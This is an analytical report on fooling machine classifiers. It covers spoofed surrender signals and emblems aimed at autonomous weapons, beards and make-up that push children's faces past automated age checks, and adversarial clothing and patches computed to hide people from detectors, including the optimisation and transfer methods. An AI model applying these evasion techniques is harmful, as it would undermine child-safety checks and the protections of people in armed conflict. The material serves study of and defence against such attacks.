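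*Surrender beacons.* Every military unit could carry a transmitter that sends an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and tanks, less so for every infantry unit, and wildly implausible for militias and insurgents. Weapons would still have to recognise gestures unless armies agreed that only a beacon signal counted as surrender to a machine. Under that rule, a soldier who had lost his beacon could raise his hands in full view and still be a lawful target. Sparrow leaves open whether such a rule would be acceptable, since attempts to surrender to human soldiers sometimes fail too.

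Armies could restrict autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Sparrow thinks this is the most promising approach. The American CAPTOR mine, for example, launched a torpedo at submerged submarines, and a submarine that surrenders usually surfaces. The restriction would rule out using autonomous weapons against infantry in cities and jungles, where he considers surrender hardest to recognise. Infantry are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

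If none of these proposals is enough, much depends on the time between launch and impact. A heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and its target could surrender in that time. Sparrow regards hitting a ship that has done so as a tragedy but not a crime, because whoever fired the torpedo could check the target first. An underwater drone that patrols a wide area for weeks is different, since nobody has checked whether the particular ship it attacks has surrendered. Using such a drone might break the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, depending on whether the ban only forbids armies to deliberately deny the enemy a chance to surrender or also requires them to preserve that chance.

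### The compliance paradox

Suppose a weapon detects every protected signal but can't tell sincere signals from false ones. Any change that makes it spare more sincere people will also make it spare more pretenders, at the same rate. If engineers set it to spare 60 per cent of people who signal, it attacks 40 of every 100 who really surrender and spares 60 of every 100 pretenders. If they set it to spare 99 per cent, it attacks only one sincere person in 100 but spares 99 of every 100 pretenders.

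The more faithfully a military system respects protected signals, the more an enemy gains by faking them. The lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei call this the compliance paradox in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). If the law did not forbid faking these signals, armies would have a strong incentive to build systems that ignore them, and people entitled to protection would suffer.

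In one scenario, a convoy of uncrewed vehicles transmits the codes of a humanitarian mission, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system classifies it as medical, so a second system holds fire. Minutes later the vehicles release armed drones, which kill or injure people on the defending side. The spoofed codes, movement and register entries all agreed, and they deceived the systems without anyone posing or any human misreading anything.

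It is unclear whether deceiving a classifier in this way counts as perfidy. Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and a classifier has neither. If perfidy requires a deceived human mind, deceiving only the software falls outside the ban. White and colleagues propose a functional reading, based on what the signal caused the system to do. Under this reading, the system relied on the signal if it classified the convoy as protected and for that reason held back an otherwise lawful attack. They argue that the ban exists to keep protective signals usable, so it should not matter whether a person or a program receives them.

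They would extend the reading to signals that no human would recognise. An attacker might transmit what sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's software report a medical convoy. They would treat this adversarial example, which imitates a protected status, much like a false red cross if the attacker used it deliberately and exploited the result.

White and colleagues think the main weakness of machines against this kind of deception is that they apply rules consistently. An enemy can probe a system that always applies the same rule until he knows what triggers it, then use the same trick against every copy. Human soldiers vary, so someone who has fooled one can't count on fooling the next. White and colleagues see some merit in the objection that machines should be harder to deceive in this way than people, since perfidy often exploits human feelings, as when the sight of a wounded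 man makes a soldier hesitate, and software has no fear or empathy. But they think this objection overlooks the problem of consistency.

The functional reading is a proposed interpretation of the treaty, and it would leave some deceptions unpunished. It covers only deliberate deception, so a state could claim that its system had learned the deception by accident, and disproving this might require access to the system. The deception must also harm people. A soldier who waves a white flag at a robot and then blows it up has killed nobody, so Article 37 does not seem to apply, though other rules forbid misusing the white flag.

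### Killing the sincere and sparing the pretender

Whoever sets the threshold for such a weapon has to weigh two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that a person who shows the signs of surrender is sincere. Let K be the harm done by killing someone who is sincere, and S the harm done by sparing someone who is pretending. Attacking then causes less expected harm than holding fire only if

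p × K < (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p < S / (K + S).

If killing a sincere person is nine times as bad as sparing a pretender, firing does less harm than holding fire only when the chance that the person is sincere is below one in ten. If 100 soldiers surrender sincerely, more than 900 others would have to feign surrender before firing on everyone with raised hands did less harm than firing on none of them. If the two errors were equally bad, just over 100 pretenders would be enough.

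People who have clearly surrendered keep their legal protection however many others are pretending, so this calculation cannot decide whether they may be attacked. An attacker needs grounds to think that these particular people are feigning, and a general rate of faking seems unable to provide them. The formula still shows why the weapon's surroundings matter, because S depends on who is exposed if the surrender is false.

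Someone feigning surrender can shoot the soldiers who come to capture him, or set off a grenade beside them. If a robot approaches him instead, he can at worst destroy some metal, according to Oleg Fedorishin, head of research at the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, in Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete*. Fedorishin's company sells robots, but his point is sound as long as nobody nearby depends on the robot's judgement. A low S is a reason to hold fire even when most surrenders are probably false. In the convoy example, S was high because people were behind the machines that held fire.

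### An emblem that machines can read

Another approach is to give protected people and places a signal that is harder to fake than a gesture. The red cross is a painted sign, visible at fairly short range and in good light. A missile launched from far away may rely on radar or heat and may not distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier of the same model. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, propose a version that works across many frequencies, so that weapons with different sensors can detect it. The German defence ministry funded the work.

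Under the procedure, a hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon works out its position by satellite and checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered at that place and whether the code is authentic. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag responds, the weapon must break off the attack and leave the area. If the weapon can't reach the database, a human operator could decide.

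To prevent forgery, the emblem would carry a digital certificate, a file that a trusted authority signs cryptographically. Websites already prove their identity this way. Hinck and colleagues suggest the International Committee of the Red Cross as the authority, which could revoke the certificate of a misused emblem, or all the certificates of a side that cheats. A practical obstacle is that a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a simple radio tag holds about one.

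A certificate can prove who issued an emblem, but not what its holder is doing. An ambulance carrying ammunition would still pass the check until someone reported it, and if a drone had a poor radio link, its operators might never learn that it had spared anything. Revoking all of one side's certificates would also deprive its real hospitals of the signal, and jamming could do the same. Hinck and colleagues warn that the emblem may be more tempting to misuse than a painted cross because it can halt an attack automatically. Even if a human checks doubtful cases, the attack has to stop in the meantime, which gives a deceiver time to prepare a defence or destroy the weapon.

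Wounded and surrendering soldiers are harder to protect because most carry no transmitter. One suggestion is to put a radio tag on every portable weapon in the world instead, and treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would require manufacturers everywhere to cooperate and armies to refit their existing guns. A fighter could also gain protection by removing the tag.

The other suggestion is to use appearance to recognise people who are surrendering or injured. A model would combine ordinary and thermal video, estimate each person's posture and consider the surrounding situation. Hinck and colleagues want it to look for combatants and treat everyone else as protected. This puts the burden on the attacker, whereas under a strict beacon rule a soldier without a device remains a target. However, a fighter could then gain protection just by not looking like a combatant.

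They acknowledge that an enemy could work out which postures the model associates with protected people and train soldiers to imitate them. They propose using a second network to produce manipulated images during training, so that the model learns to resist them. This may help against doctored pictures, but it's less clear that it would help against a healthy man who lies down as a wounded one would, since his picture hasn't been altered. The proposed training data include films and video games, in which surrenders and injuries are acted or animated. A model trained on them could do worse on real cases, as the pain detectors did on spontaneous expressions.

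Hinck and colleagues report no test of their proposal, so they give no figure for how often such a model would miss a real surrender or accept a false one. Tests of person detectors, such as one in which US Marines evaded detection, show whether software can detect people at all, not whether it can recognise that they have surrendered.

### The surrender near Kharkiv

Soldiers have already surrendered to machines, but with people watching through the cameras. On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade published a video of Russian soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots in the Kharkiv region. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko reported for CNN that two men followed orders with their hands in the air, and that a pilot miles from the front line controlled the machines.

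According to the brigade's post, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026), flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked the Russian position. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the survivors signalled that they wanted to surrender, and drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. The unit's commander told CNN that the unit took the position without firing a shot, which must mean without gunfire, since the attack used explosives. The account comes from the brigade, which did not give the exact date of the operation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025).

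*Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, published by Militarnyi, reports that Russian soldiers facing ground robots wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and that Ukrainian forces identified the message through a drone. A person could understand this improvised signal at once, but a model that had learned only postures and official emblems could easily have missed it.

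Later cases also involved human operators. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes three Russians surrendering to a remotely piloted ground vehicle near Lyman in January 2026. It says this was probably the first recorded case of its kind, which conflicts with the brigade's claim for Kharkiv. In footage of three Russians surrendering to a DevDroid robot that month, the men walk with raised arms, then lie down. Fedorishin suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby.

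Ukraine has tried to standardise surrender signals. In 2022 it published a video that taught Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone, Antena 3 reports. An agreed procedure makes a sincere surrender easier for a pilot or software to recognise, but soldiers can also use the video to learn how to fake one.

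## Make-up, false beards and other changes that shift an age estimate

Age, unlike surrender, doesn't depend on what a person intends, but it is hard for software to judge because people can buy or draw many of its visible signs. In 2026 two research groups tested 14 models between them to measure how far beards, grey hair and make-up shift age estimates. Both groups altered photos on a computer rather than putting disguises on real children.

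### How a beard becomes evidence of age

Suppose a disguise adds Δ years to f(x), the estimated age of the undisguised face. It gets the person past the threshold τ when

f(x) + Δ ≥ τ, which is the same as Δ ≥ τ − f(x).

A teenager whose age the software estimates at 17 needs to raise that estimate by one year to pass a threshold of 18, while a child estimated at 12 needs to raise it by six. The average shift is therefore a poor guide to how many children get through, because that also depends on how many start close to the threshold.

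Beards shift the estimate because age estimation models are trained on photos in which people with beards tend to be older. Each photo is labelled with an age, and training adjusts the model until its errors are small. Suppose that, among faces with equally smooth skin, the average age is 14 without a beard and 24 with one. A model that adds ten years whenever it detects a beard will make smaller errors on these photos than a model that ignores beards. Hardly any of the photos show a bearded child, so training does little to correct the model for adding those years to a child's age.

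Lipstick probably becomes a shortcut in the same way, since most people who wear it in photos are grown women. Sarridis and colleagues compare such shortcuts to a known fault in classifiers trained on a collection of celebrity photos, which use hair colour to judge gender because blond hair and being female go together so often in those photos. In one of their examples, red lipstick on a 6-year-old led five of seven models to estimate the child's age as 13 or older, and drawn stubble led four to do so.

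An ordinary accuracy test won't expose a model that relies on beards to estimate age. The test photos usually resemble the training photos, so the model does well on both.

### Four changes made by an image generator

Many online services in Britain must now determine whether their users are at least 18, according to the *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* by Ofcom, the communications regulator. In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can do this when cosmetic changes make people look older. They took 329 photos of people aged 10 to 21 from public research collections, 168 of them under 18, and used Google's image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to add a full beard, grey hair, make-up or wrinkles. They then ran the original and edited photos through five specialised age estimators and three general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI.

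The *attack conversion rate* is the share of people first classified as minors, whatever their true age, that the model classifies as adults after the change. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Change | Average shift in estimated age | Average conversion rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | +3.6 years | 47% | 28–69% |
| Grey hair | +2.1 years | 23% | 13–33% |
| Make-up | about 0 | 37% | 29–49% |
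| Wrinkles | +1.5 years | 27% | 19–34% |
| All four | +7.7 years | 69% | 59–83% |

The changes pushed age estimates past 18 most often for people aged 15 to 17. A single change rarely did so for 10- to 12-year-olds, because the models' original estimates for them were too far below 18.

The highest figure, 83 per cent, comes from an older model called DEX and is based on only 41 photos, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 69 to 92 per cent. Even without disguises, DEX classified only 57 of the 329 people as minors, although 168 were, so it must have misclassified at least 111 minors as adults. The conversion rate excludes those minors. It also counts some adults as successful attacks. For example, a 19-year-old is counted if a model classified them as a minor without a beard and, correctly, as an adult with one.

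Unlike the study, real gates often leave a margin. The average shift of 7.7 years would raise an estimate of 16 to about 24, still short of the challenge age of 25 that some operators use. But the shift varied widely between faces. The paper shows four children aged 11 to 15 whom MiVOLO, one of the specialised estimators, had put at 13 or 15. With all four changes, its estimates were 25, 36, 23 and 20, so two of the four would have passed even at 25. For one 12-year-old among them, the beard alone raised the estimate from 13 to 33.

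A casual observer would probably notice a full, greying beard on a 12-year-old, although Shen and colleagues say the changes would be invisible to one. But an automated check has no human observer, so a disguise that wouldn't fool a person can still work.

The generator refused some requests, mostly for pictures of minors. Of the 22 photos missing from the beard test, 86 per cent showed minors, compared with 51 per cent of the whole set. Shen and colleagues infer that the true conversion rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if the missing photos showed mainly younger children, who are harder to pass off as adults.

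Five of the nine authors list an affiliation with a company, Reality Inc., and the corresponding author's email address is at scam.ai, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Sarridis and colleagues, who work at a Greek research centre and had European Union funding, provide some.

### Make-up that converts without ageing

Make-up left the average estimate where it was but still converted 37 per cent, which looks contradictory. Shen and colleagues attribute this to make-up selectively pushing faces just under the threshold over it. But the threshold plays no part in the estimate, because the models return an age and the researchers compare it with 18 afterwards. Make-up could still produce this pattern if it happened to change the apparent age of 16-year-olds more than that of other people.

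Random variation would produce much the same pattern. An image generator redraws the picture differently each time, so an age estimate may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to make-up. These changes cancel out in the average but not in the conversion rate, which is the share of people first classed as minors whose estimates rise past 18. That rate leaves out people first classed as adults whose estimates fall below 18.

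Shen and colleagues report that 74 per cent of the estimates moved by three years or less. If the changes were pure noise and followed a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation would be about 2.7 years. A face first put at 17 would then cross 18 about 36 per cent of the time, one put at 15 about 13 per cent, and one put at 12 about 1 per cent. With equal numbers of faces first put at each age from 13 to 17, the conversion rate would be roughly 16 per cent even if the make-up had no effect.

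Another 11 per cent of the estimates jumped, by 5.9 years on average. This seems to leave about 15 per cent that fell by more than three years, so large falls were at least as common as large rises. The faces whose estimates jumped had started at an average of 15.9, which Shen and colleagues take to confirm their explanation. However, faces selected because their estimates rose tend to start low, just as the pupils whose marks improve most have often done badly on the first test.

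A control edit would help settle the matter. The researchers could have asked the generator to redraw each face without changing it, or to change only the background, and counted how many age estimates still crossed 18. They describe no such control, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how much the results vary between runs of the generator.

The grey hair results offer a crude substitute. In MiVOLO and DEX, grey hair raised the average estimate by half a year or less and converted 13 and 16 per cent, while make-up converted 35 per cent in both. If changing the hair colour disturbs the estimate about as much as any other redrawing, noise explains somewhat less than half of the make-up result in those models. It may explain more, because changing the hair leaves most of the face unchanged. Make-up probably gets some teenagers past these models, but far fewer than 37 per cent.

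The same noise must inflate the other conversion rates a little. It matters less for the beard, because the beard raised the average estimate in every model.

### Stubble and lipstick drawn by a program

Sarridis and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their main test by using a simple program instead of a generator. The program located the features of each face and drew stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up the same way every time, leaving the rest of the picture untouched. They tested seven models on under-age faces from three photo collections, with an age threshold of 13.

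Their main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of children correctly stopped before the change who get through after it. They also report the share of all children stopped, which averaged 87.9 per cent before any change. As an extra test, they used another image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, to produce photorealistic versions.

| Change | Flip rate, drawn | Change in share correctly stopped, drawn | Flip rate, photorealistic |
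|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | −16.8 points | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | −7.2 points | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | −1.1 points | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | −0.1 points | 15.7% |

A flip rate needs to be reported with the share of children correctly stopped, because changes in the opposite direction can cancel the flips out. The drawn moustache got 2.5 per cent of the stopped children through, but the share correctly stopped barely changed, because about as many children who had previously got through were now stopped. With stubble, most of the children whose result changed went from being stopped to getting through.

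MiVOLO's results on the UTKFace collection were among the worst. Of every 100 children aged 6 to 12, it correctly stopped 80 without a disguise and let 20 through. With drawn stubble, 49 of those 80 (61 per cent) got through, as did practically all of the original 20, so 69 of the 100 now passed. The model's average estimate rose by 7.1 years, too much to be noise. A drawn moustache had the opposite effect, raising the number stopped from 80 to 87.

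MiVOLO also raises the overall average substantially. Without it, the flip rate for stubble falls from about 21 to 15 per cent.

A photorealistic moustache flipped the result for six times as many children as a drawn one. Perhaps the models have learned what real moustaches look like, and a flat dark shape is not close enough. Redrawing part of the face with an image generator could add noise here too, but this probably didn't cause many flips by itself, because photorealistic lipstick flipped the result for slightly fewer children than drawn lipstick. The share of children correctly stopped also fell from 88 to 76 per cent with the photorealistic moustache.

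### Which models fail, and for which children

Different models rely on different shortcuts. SigLIP2 is a model that links pictures with text, and Sarridis and colleagues tested a version that an outside developer had adapted to judge age. It was especially sensitive to lipstick, which on UTKFace raised its average estimate by 8.6 years and flipped 40 per cent of the children, compared with 13 per cent for MiVOLO. Stubble flipped only 21 per cent for SigLIP2, against 61 per cent for MiVOLO.

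Beards worked less often on the general-purpose models that Shen and colleagues tested (conversion rates of 28 to 37 per cent) than on the specialised estimators (47 to 69 per cent). But grey hair added 3.0 to 5.2 years to the general-purpose models' estimates and at most 1.4 years to the specialised models' estimates. With all four changes, the conversion rates overlapped, at 59 to 71 per cent for the general-purpose models and 63 to 83 per cent for the specialised ones. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Switching from one type of model to the other might mainly change which disguise works best.

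LLaVA-1.6, another general-purpose model, was the most robust in the Greek study. Stubble changed its classification of 7 per cent of children on UTKFace and less than 2 per cent on the other two collections. Sarridis and colleagues suggest its training data or design may be responsible, but they did not establish the cause.

A buyer could not have told from accuracy alone that LLaVA-1.6 was more resistant to these changes than ViT-Age, a specialised model. Their average errors were similar, at 3.2 and 3.3 years, yet adding stubble changed ViT-Age's classification from child to adult for 37 per cent of the children in UTKFace. In Shen and colleagues' test, the model with the smallest average error, 2.7 years, had a conversion rate of 75 per cent under all four changes, which was above the average for the eight models.

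The risk also varied with children's ethnicity and sex. Averaged over the seven models, stubble flipped the result for about 24 per cent of Indian and Black children, 18 per cent of White children and 14 per cent of East Asian children. Lipstick flipped it for 11 per cent of Black children and 6 per cent of East Asian children. Eye make-up flipped it for 4.8 per cent of girls and 2.4 per cent of boys, and lipstick for 10.2 per cent of girls and 7.8 per cent of boys.

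Stubble also flipped slightly more girls than boys (19 against 18 per cent), but Sarridis and colleagues give no error margins for these groups, and a gap this small may be due to chance. The comparison covered only children aged 3 to 9, so it does not show which teenagers benefit most. Shen and colleagues included teenagers but did not report girls and boys separately, although they note that a beard is more conspicuous on a girl.

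### Retraining on disguised faces

Sarridis and colleagues also tried to repair the models. They left each model unchanged and trained a small two-layer network on its features to sort faces into under age and old enough. The training photos included children with the drawn disguises, correctly labelled as under age, so this was a modest form of adversarial training. They scored each repaired model by the lowest share of children it correctly stopped across the four disguises.

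When disguised photos made up 1 per cent of the under-age examples, MiVOLO's network scored 59 per cent with ordinary training and 93 per cent with BPA, a method that groups training photos by similar features and changes how much weight each group carries. All seven models scored between 89 and 96 per cent with BPA. MiVOLO's flip rate under stubble fell to 3.7 per cent, about 31 points lower than with ordinary training.

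Ordinary training also improved with more disguised photos, reaching 81 per cent for MiVOLO when they made up 10 per cent of the training photos. Not every specialised method improved on ordinary training. At the same share, GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the worst errors, scored 82 per cent for ViT-Age, compared with 94 per cent for ordinary training.

These scores come only from under-age faces, so a network that blocked everybody would score 100 per cent. Sarridis and colleagues do not report how many adults the retrained networks wrongly blocked. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from distinguishing minors from adults more accurately and how much from blocking more people of any age.

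The training may also have introduced a new shortcut. Only children had drawn disguises in the training photos, so the networks could have learned to treat a drawn beard as a sign of childhood instead of ignoring it. That would help against the four drawings used in both training and testing, but might not help against a convincing false beard. The researchers had photorealistic versions of the disguises but report no test of the retrained networks on them. Adding the same drawings to adults' photos during training would have removed this shortcut.

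### Removing make-up from the picture

Another approach is to edit the photo and leave the age estimator unchanged. In *DiffClean*, Gavas, Hegde and colleagues (2025) erased make-up with a text-guided image generator before software estimated the person's age. They report that this improved accuracy at telling minors from adults by 4.8 per cent.

That is a small gain, but it can't be compared directly with the 37 per cent for make-up, because that figure is a conversion rate and this one is accuracy over minors and adults together. In a supplement to the workshop version, Gavas, Hegde and colleagues (2026) tested another set of photos with make-up added by a program. Accuracy on these was already 93.7 per cent before cleaning, which left little to improve. The supplement also shows the method failing on Halloween-style make-up, which it reduced but could not fully remove.

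*AIFR* (2026), a paper on face recognition, warns that removing make-up can leave traces of it and introduce flaws, both of which can distort the cues to a person's identity. They might also distort cues to age, though the paper did not test this.

A beard would be harder to remove than make-up, because an image generator would have to fill in the chin underneath, and the age estimate would depend partly on whether that chin looked like a boy's or a man's. Unless the software could tell false beards from real ones, it would also have to remove the beard from the image of every bearded man who used the service.

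### What children report

No experiment has tested these disguises on real faces with a functioning age check, so the other evidence comes from families. *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a study by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, includes a mother's account that her 12-year-old son drew a moustache on himself with an eyebrow pencil and that a platform verified him as 15. Interest grew after her account, which Euronews (2026) and others reported.

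The boy may not have needed the moustache. Another 12-year-old in the study said that the face scan on the gaming platform Roblox had also estimated his age as 15, and he mentioned no disguise. In the Greek simulations, a drawn moustache was the least effective of the four changes. Some models put many children above the threshold even without a disguise.

Internet Matters also surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in September and October 2025. Thirty-two per cent said they had got past an age check in the previous two months, but most of the methods they reported did not involve their faces. Thirteen per cent had entered a false birthday, 9 per cent had used someone else's login and 8 per cent someone else's device. Three per cent had used a random photo to pass a facial age check.

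Drawn facial hair came up only in the focus groups, which included 23 children, but Internet Matters' summary for parents, *Are children safer online?*, gives it as an example beside the 32 per cent, which makes it look like part of the survey result. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, asked about this. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* says that Internet Matters confirmed the example came from the focus groups and not the survey.

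A larger survey suggests that disguises are uncommon. BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 for *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the British government commissioned. Thirty-nine per cent had got round some kind of check at least once, and 24 per cent had done so by pretending to be someone old enough. Of that 24 per cent, 45 per cent mentioned a false birth date and 6 per cent mentioned altered images or disguises, or about 1.4 per cent of all the children. The true figure may be higher, because many children chose not to say how they had done it.

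Only 26 per cent of the children in that survey had encountered a facial age check, so most had no reason to try a disguise. Even if all of the 1.4 per cent who used a disguise had used it on a face scan, they would make up about one in 18 of the children who had encountered one. Disguises could become more common as platforms replace date-of-birth forms with face scans.

Estimates of how many children get around age checks by any method vary widely. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports that only 5 per cent of children in the regulator's research said they had bypassed an age gate. The estimates probably differ largely because the surveys counted different things as a check. None of them measures how often disguises work, because researchers would also need to know how many children tried one and failed.

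The providers' association blames successful tricks on poor products and argues that a drawn moustache or a cartoon character should not fool a credible liveness check. Such a check might well reject a video game character held up to the camera. But a 12-year-old with a drawn moustache is a live person, so blocking him depends on the age estimator, unless the platform has other evidence of his age.

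## Camouflage and computed patterns that hide a person or change the label

A drawn moustache adds a feature that models associate with adulthood. People can also fool a classifier by looking unlike anything in its training data, or by wearing a pattern computed to produce a wrong answer. Most experiments with such patterns target software that detects people or recognises faces, so their results apply only by analogy to classifiers that judge a person's state.

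### Eight Marines and a sensor

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed a sensor to warn soldiers of people approaching them in a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to produce training data. On the seventh day, the Marines had to try to touch the sensor without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

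Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, told this story to Paul Scharre, who retells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. The story is one participant's recollection, not a published experiment, and the article gives no figure for how often the sensor detected people who walked up to it normally.

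Scharre attributes the failure to *distributional shift*, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The sensor's software had learned what walking people look like, and a somersaulting body has a different outline. The two Marines who somersaulted are the clearest example because they were in full view. The box and the tree also blocked the sensor's view, so training on more kinds of movement would have helped less in those cases. A human guard would still have been suspicious of a moving cardboard box with giggling coming from inside it.

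Scharre told the magazine that the test did not indicate what such systems could do by 2023. More varied training data would probably have dealt with the somersaults. But he expects that there will always be unusual cases and that an enemy will keep looking for them. Someone who isn't trying to deceive the model, such as a wounded soldier dragging himself along the ground, may look as unlike its training images as a somersaulting Marine does.

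### How a computed change flips an answer

The Marines had to guess what would work, but an attacker who has the model can calculate it. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in S,

where x is the original image, f the model, y the true label, L the loss and S the set of changes the attacker is able or willing to make.

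S depends on the kind of attack. A digital attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. An *adversarial patch* is a printed or worn pattern that can use any colour the printer can produce, but only within a limited area. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) computes face-paint patterns and restricts S to stripes and chevrons wide enough for a person to paint.

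A model with three features shows how the calculation works. Suppose it gives them the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero. One image scores 0.6, so its margin is 0.6. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.2. Lowering the first feature by 0.2 takes 0.4 off the score, raising the second takes off 0.2, and lowering the third takes off 0.1. The score falls by

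0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7,

from 0.6 to −0.1, and the model no longer reports a person.

Random changes of the same size would probably have failed, because only one of the eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.2 flips the answer. The next best lowers the score by 0.5, which isn't enough.

The advantage of a calculated change over a random one grows with the number of features. Face recognition models often take colour images of 112 by 112 pixels, which contain 37,632 numbers. If a linear model gave every number a weight of the same size, the best coordinated change would move the score about 194 times (the square root of 37,632) as far as a typical random one. The change to each number can then be too small to see. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, note that early research attributed the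 weakness of neural networks to this kind of "excessive linearity". Real networks are roughly linear only over very small changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the slopes and repeats.

The objective above only requires a wrong answer. If the only labels are drowsy and awake, an image that is no longer classified as drowsy is classified as awake. With many labels, an attacker who wants a particular one has to steer the model towards it, which is harder. *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in face recognition, patches computed on one model and used on another have had less success at impersonating someone.

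### Attacking a model without having it

Few attackers have a copy of the model they want to fool. They can instead compute a pattern on a different model, called a *surrogate*, and hope that the attack *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the target.

In the linear example, suppose the target's weights are 1.8, −0.8 and −0.4. The first two weights have the same signs as in the original model, but the third does not. The change computed on the original model lowers the target's score by 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.44. That changes the label of an image with a margin of 0.4 but not one with a margin of 0.6. Models trained for the same task on similar photos probably rely on similar features, which would explain why attacks often transfer, though they usually work less well on the target.

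In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a shirt, trousers and hat with a pattern computed to hide the wearer from YOLOv3, a widely used program that finds people and objects in pictures. They also tested the pattern on four other detectors. In simulated video, the detectors missed the wearer in 85 to 95 per cent of frames. With real clothes, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86 per cent of frames, but Deformable DETR, the detector least like YOLOv3, missed the wearer in only 63 per cent.

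Other patterns transfer much less well. *VFACamou* (2026) compared several attacks on eight detectors. An older patch called AdvYolo succeeded 48 per cent of the time against one detector and 0.1 per cent against another.

### Keeping a pattern effective as the wearer moves

A pattern computed for a single photo may fail as soon as the wearer turns. The standard remedy is *expectation over transformations*, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker simulates many views of the pattern and minimises the average score:

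minimise E[s(t(x, p))] over all patterns p that can be made,

where p is the pattern, t is a randomly chosen combination of angle, distance and lighting, s is the detector's score for the person, and E is the average over all t.

Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score by 0.9 from the front and 0.1 from the side, while another lowers it by 0.65 from both. If a person's score is 0.6 above the detection threshold from either direction, the first pattern hides them only from the front, while the second hides them from both. An attacker who optimised on a frontal photo alone would choose the first pattern. Averaging over both views would lead the attacker to choose the second, because its average reduction is 0.65 and the first pattern's is 0.5.

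Zhou and colleagues simulated a walking figure under varying light, from different camera directions, and in fabrics from soft to stiff. They also gave extra weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, because a single detection can reveal the wearer. In tests with real clothes, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86 per cent of frames. That share fell to 57 per cent without the fabric simulation and to 71 per cent without the extra weighting.

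This method prepares a pattern only for the conditions the attacker simulates. Zhou and colleagues kept the simulated camera 4 metres from the wearer and pointed down at 40 to 70 degrees, so their results are weak evidence of how the pattern would perform against a camera at eye level 20 metres away.

### From eyeglass frames to clothing

Physical attacks of this kind began with face recognition. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues computed patterns for eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass as someone else, according to a survey by Wei and colleagues. In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced adversarial patches that could be printed and placed in a scene. In *On adversarial patches* (2019), Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues attacked a leading face recognition model with printed patches for the nose, the forehead or a pair of glasses.

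Make-up was another way to put a computed pattern on a face. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), 20 participants walked along a corridor three times, once without make-up, once with computed make-up and once with randomly chosen make-up. The walk with random make-up separated the effect of the computed design from the effect of wearing make-up at all. *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application* (2021) tried to allow for the mistakes people make when they apply such a design by hand. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses and tried to reproduce set poses and lighting.

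In 2019, Thys and colleagues designed a printable patch that hid people from person detectors. A patch covers little of the body, so it stops working when the wearer turns away from the camera. Researchers therefore designed patterns for T-shirts and then for whole outfits.

### Tests of clothing on person detectors

Clothing with a computed pattern can look much like ordinary camouflage. For *AdvTiles* (2026), Wang, Long and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used a program to design small tiles and arrange them over a shirt and trousers. When they tested real clothes, the pattern hid the wearer more than 90 per cent of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The researchers do not say in the main text how many people wore the clothes.

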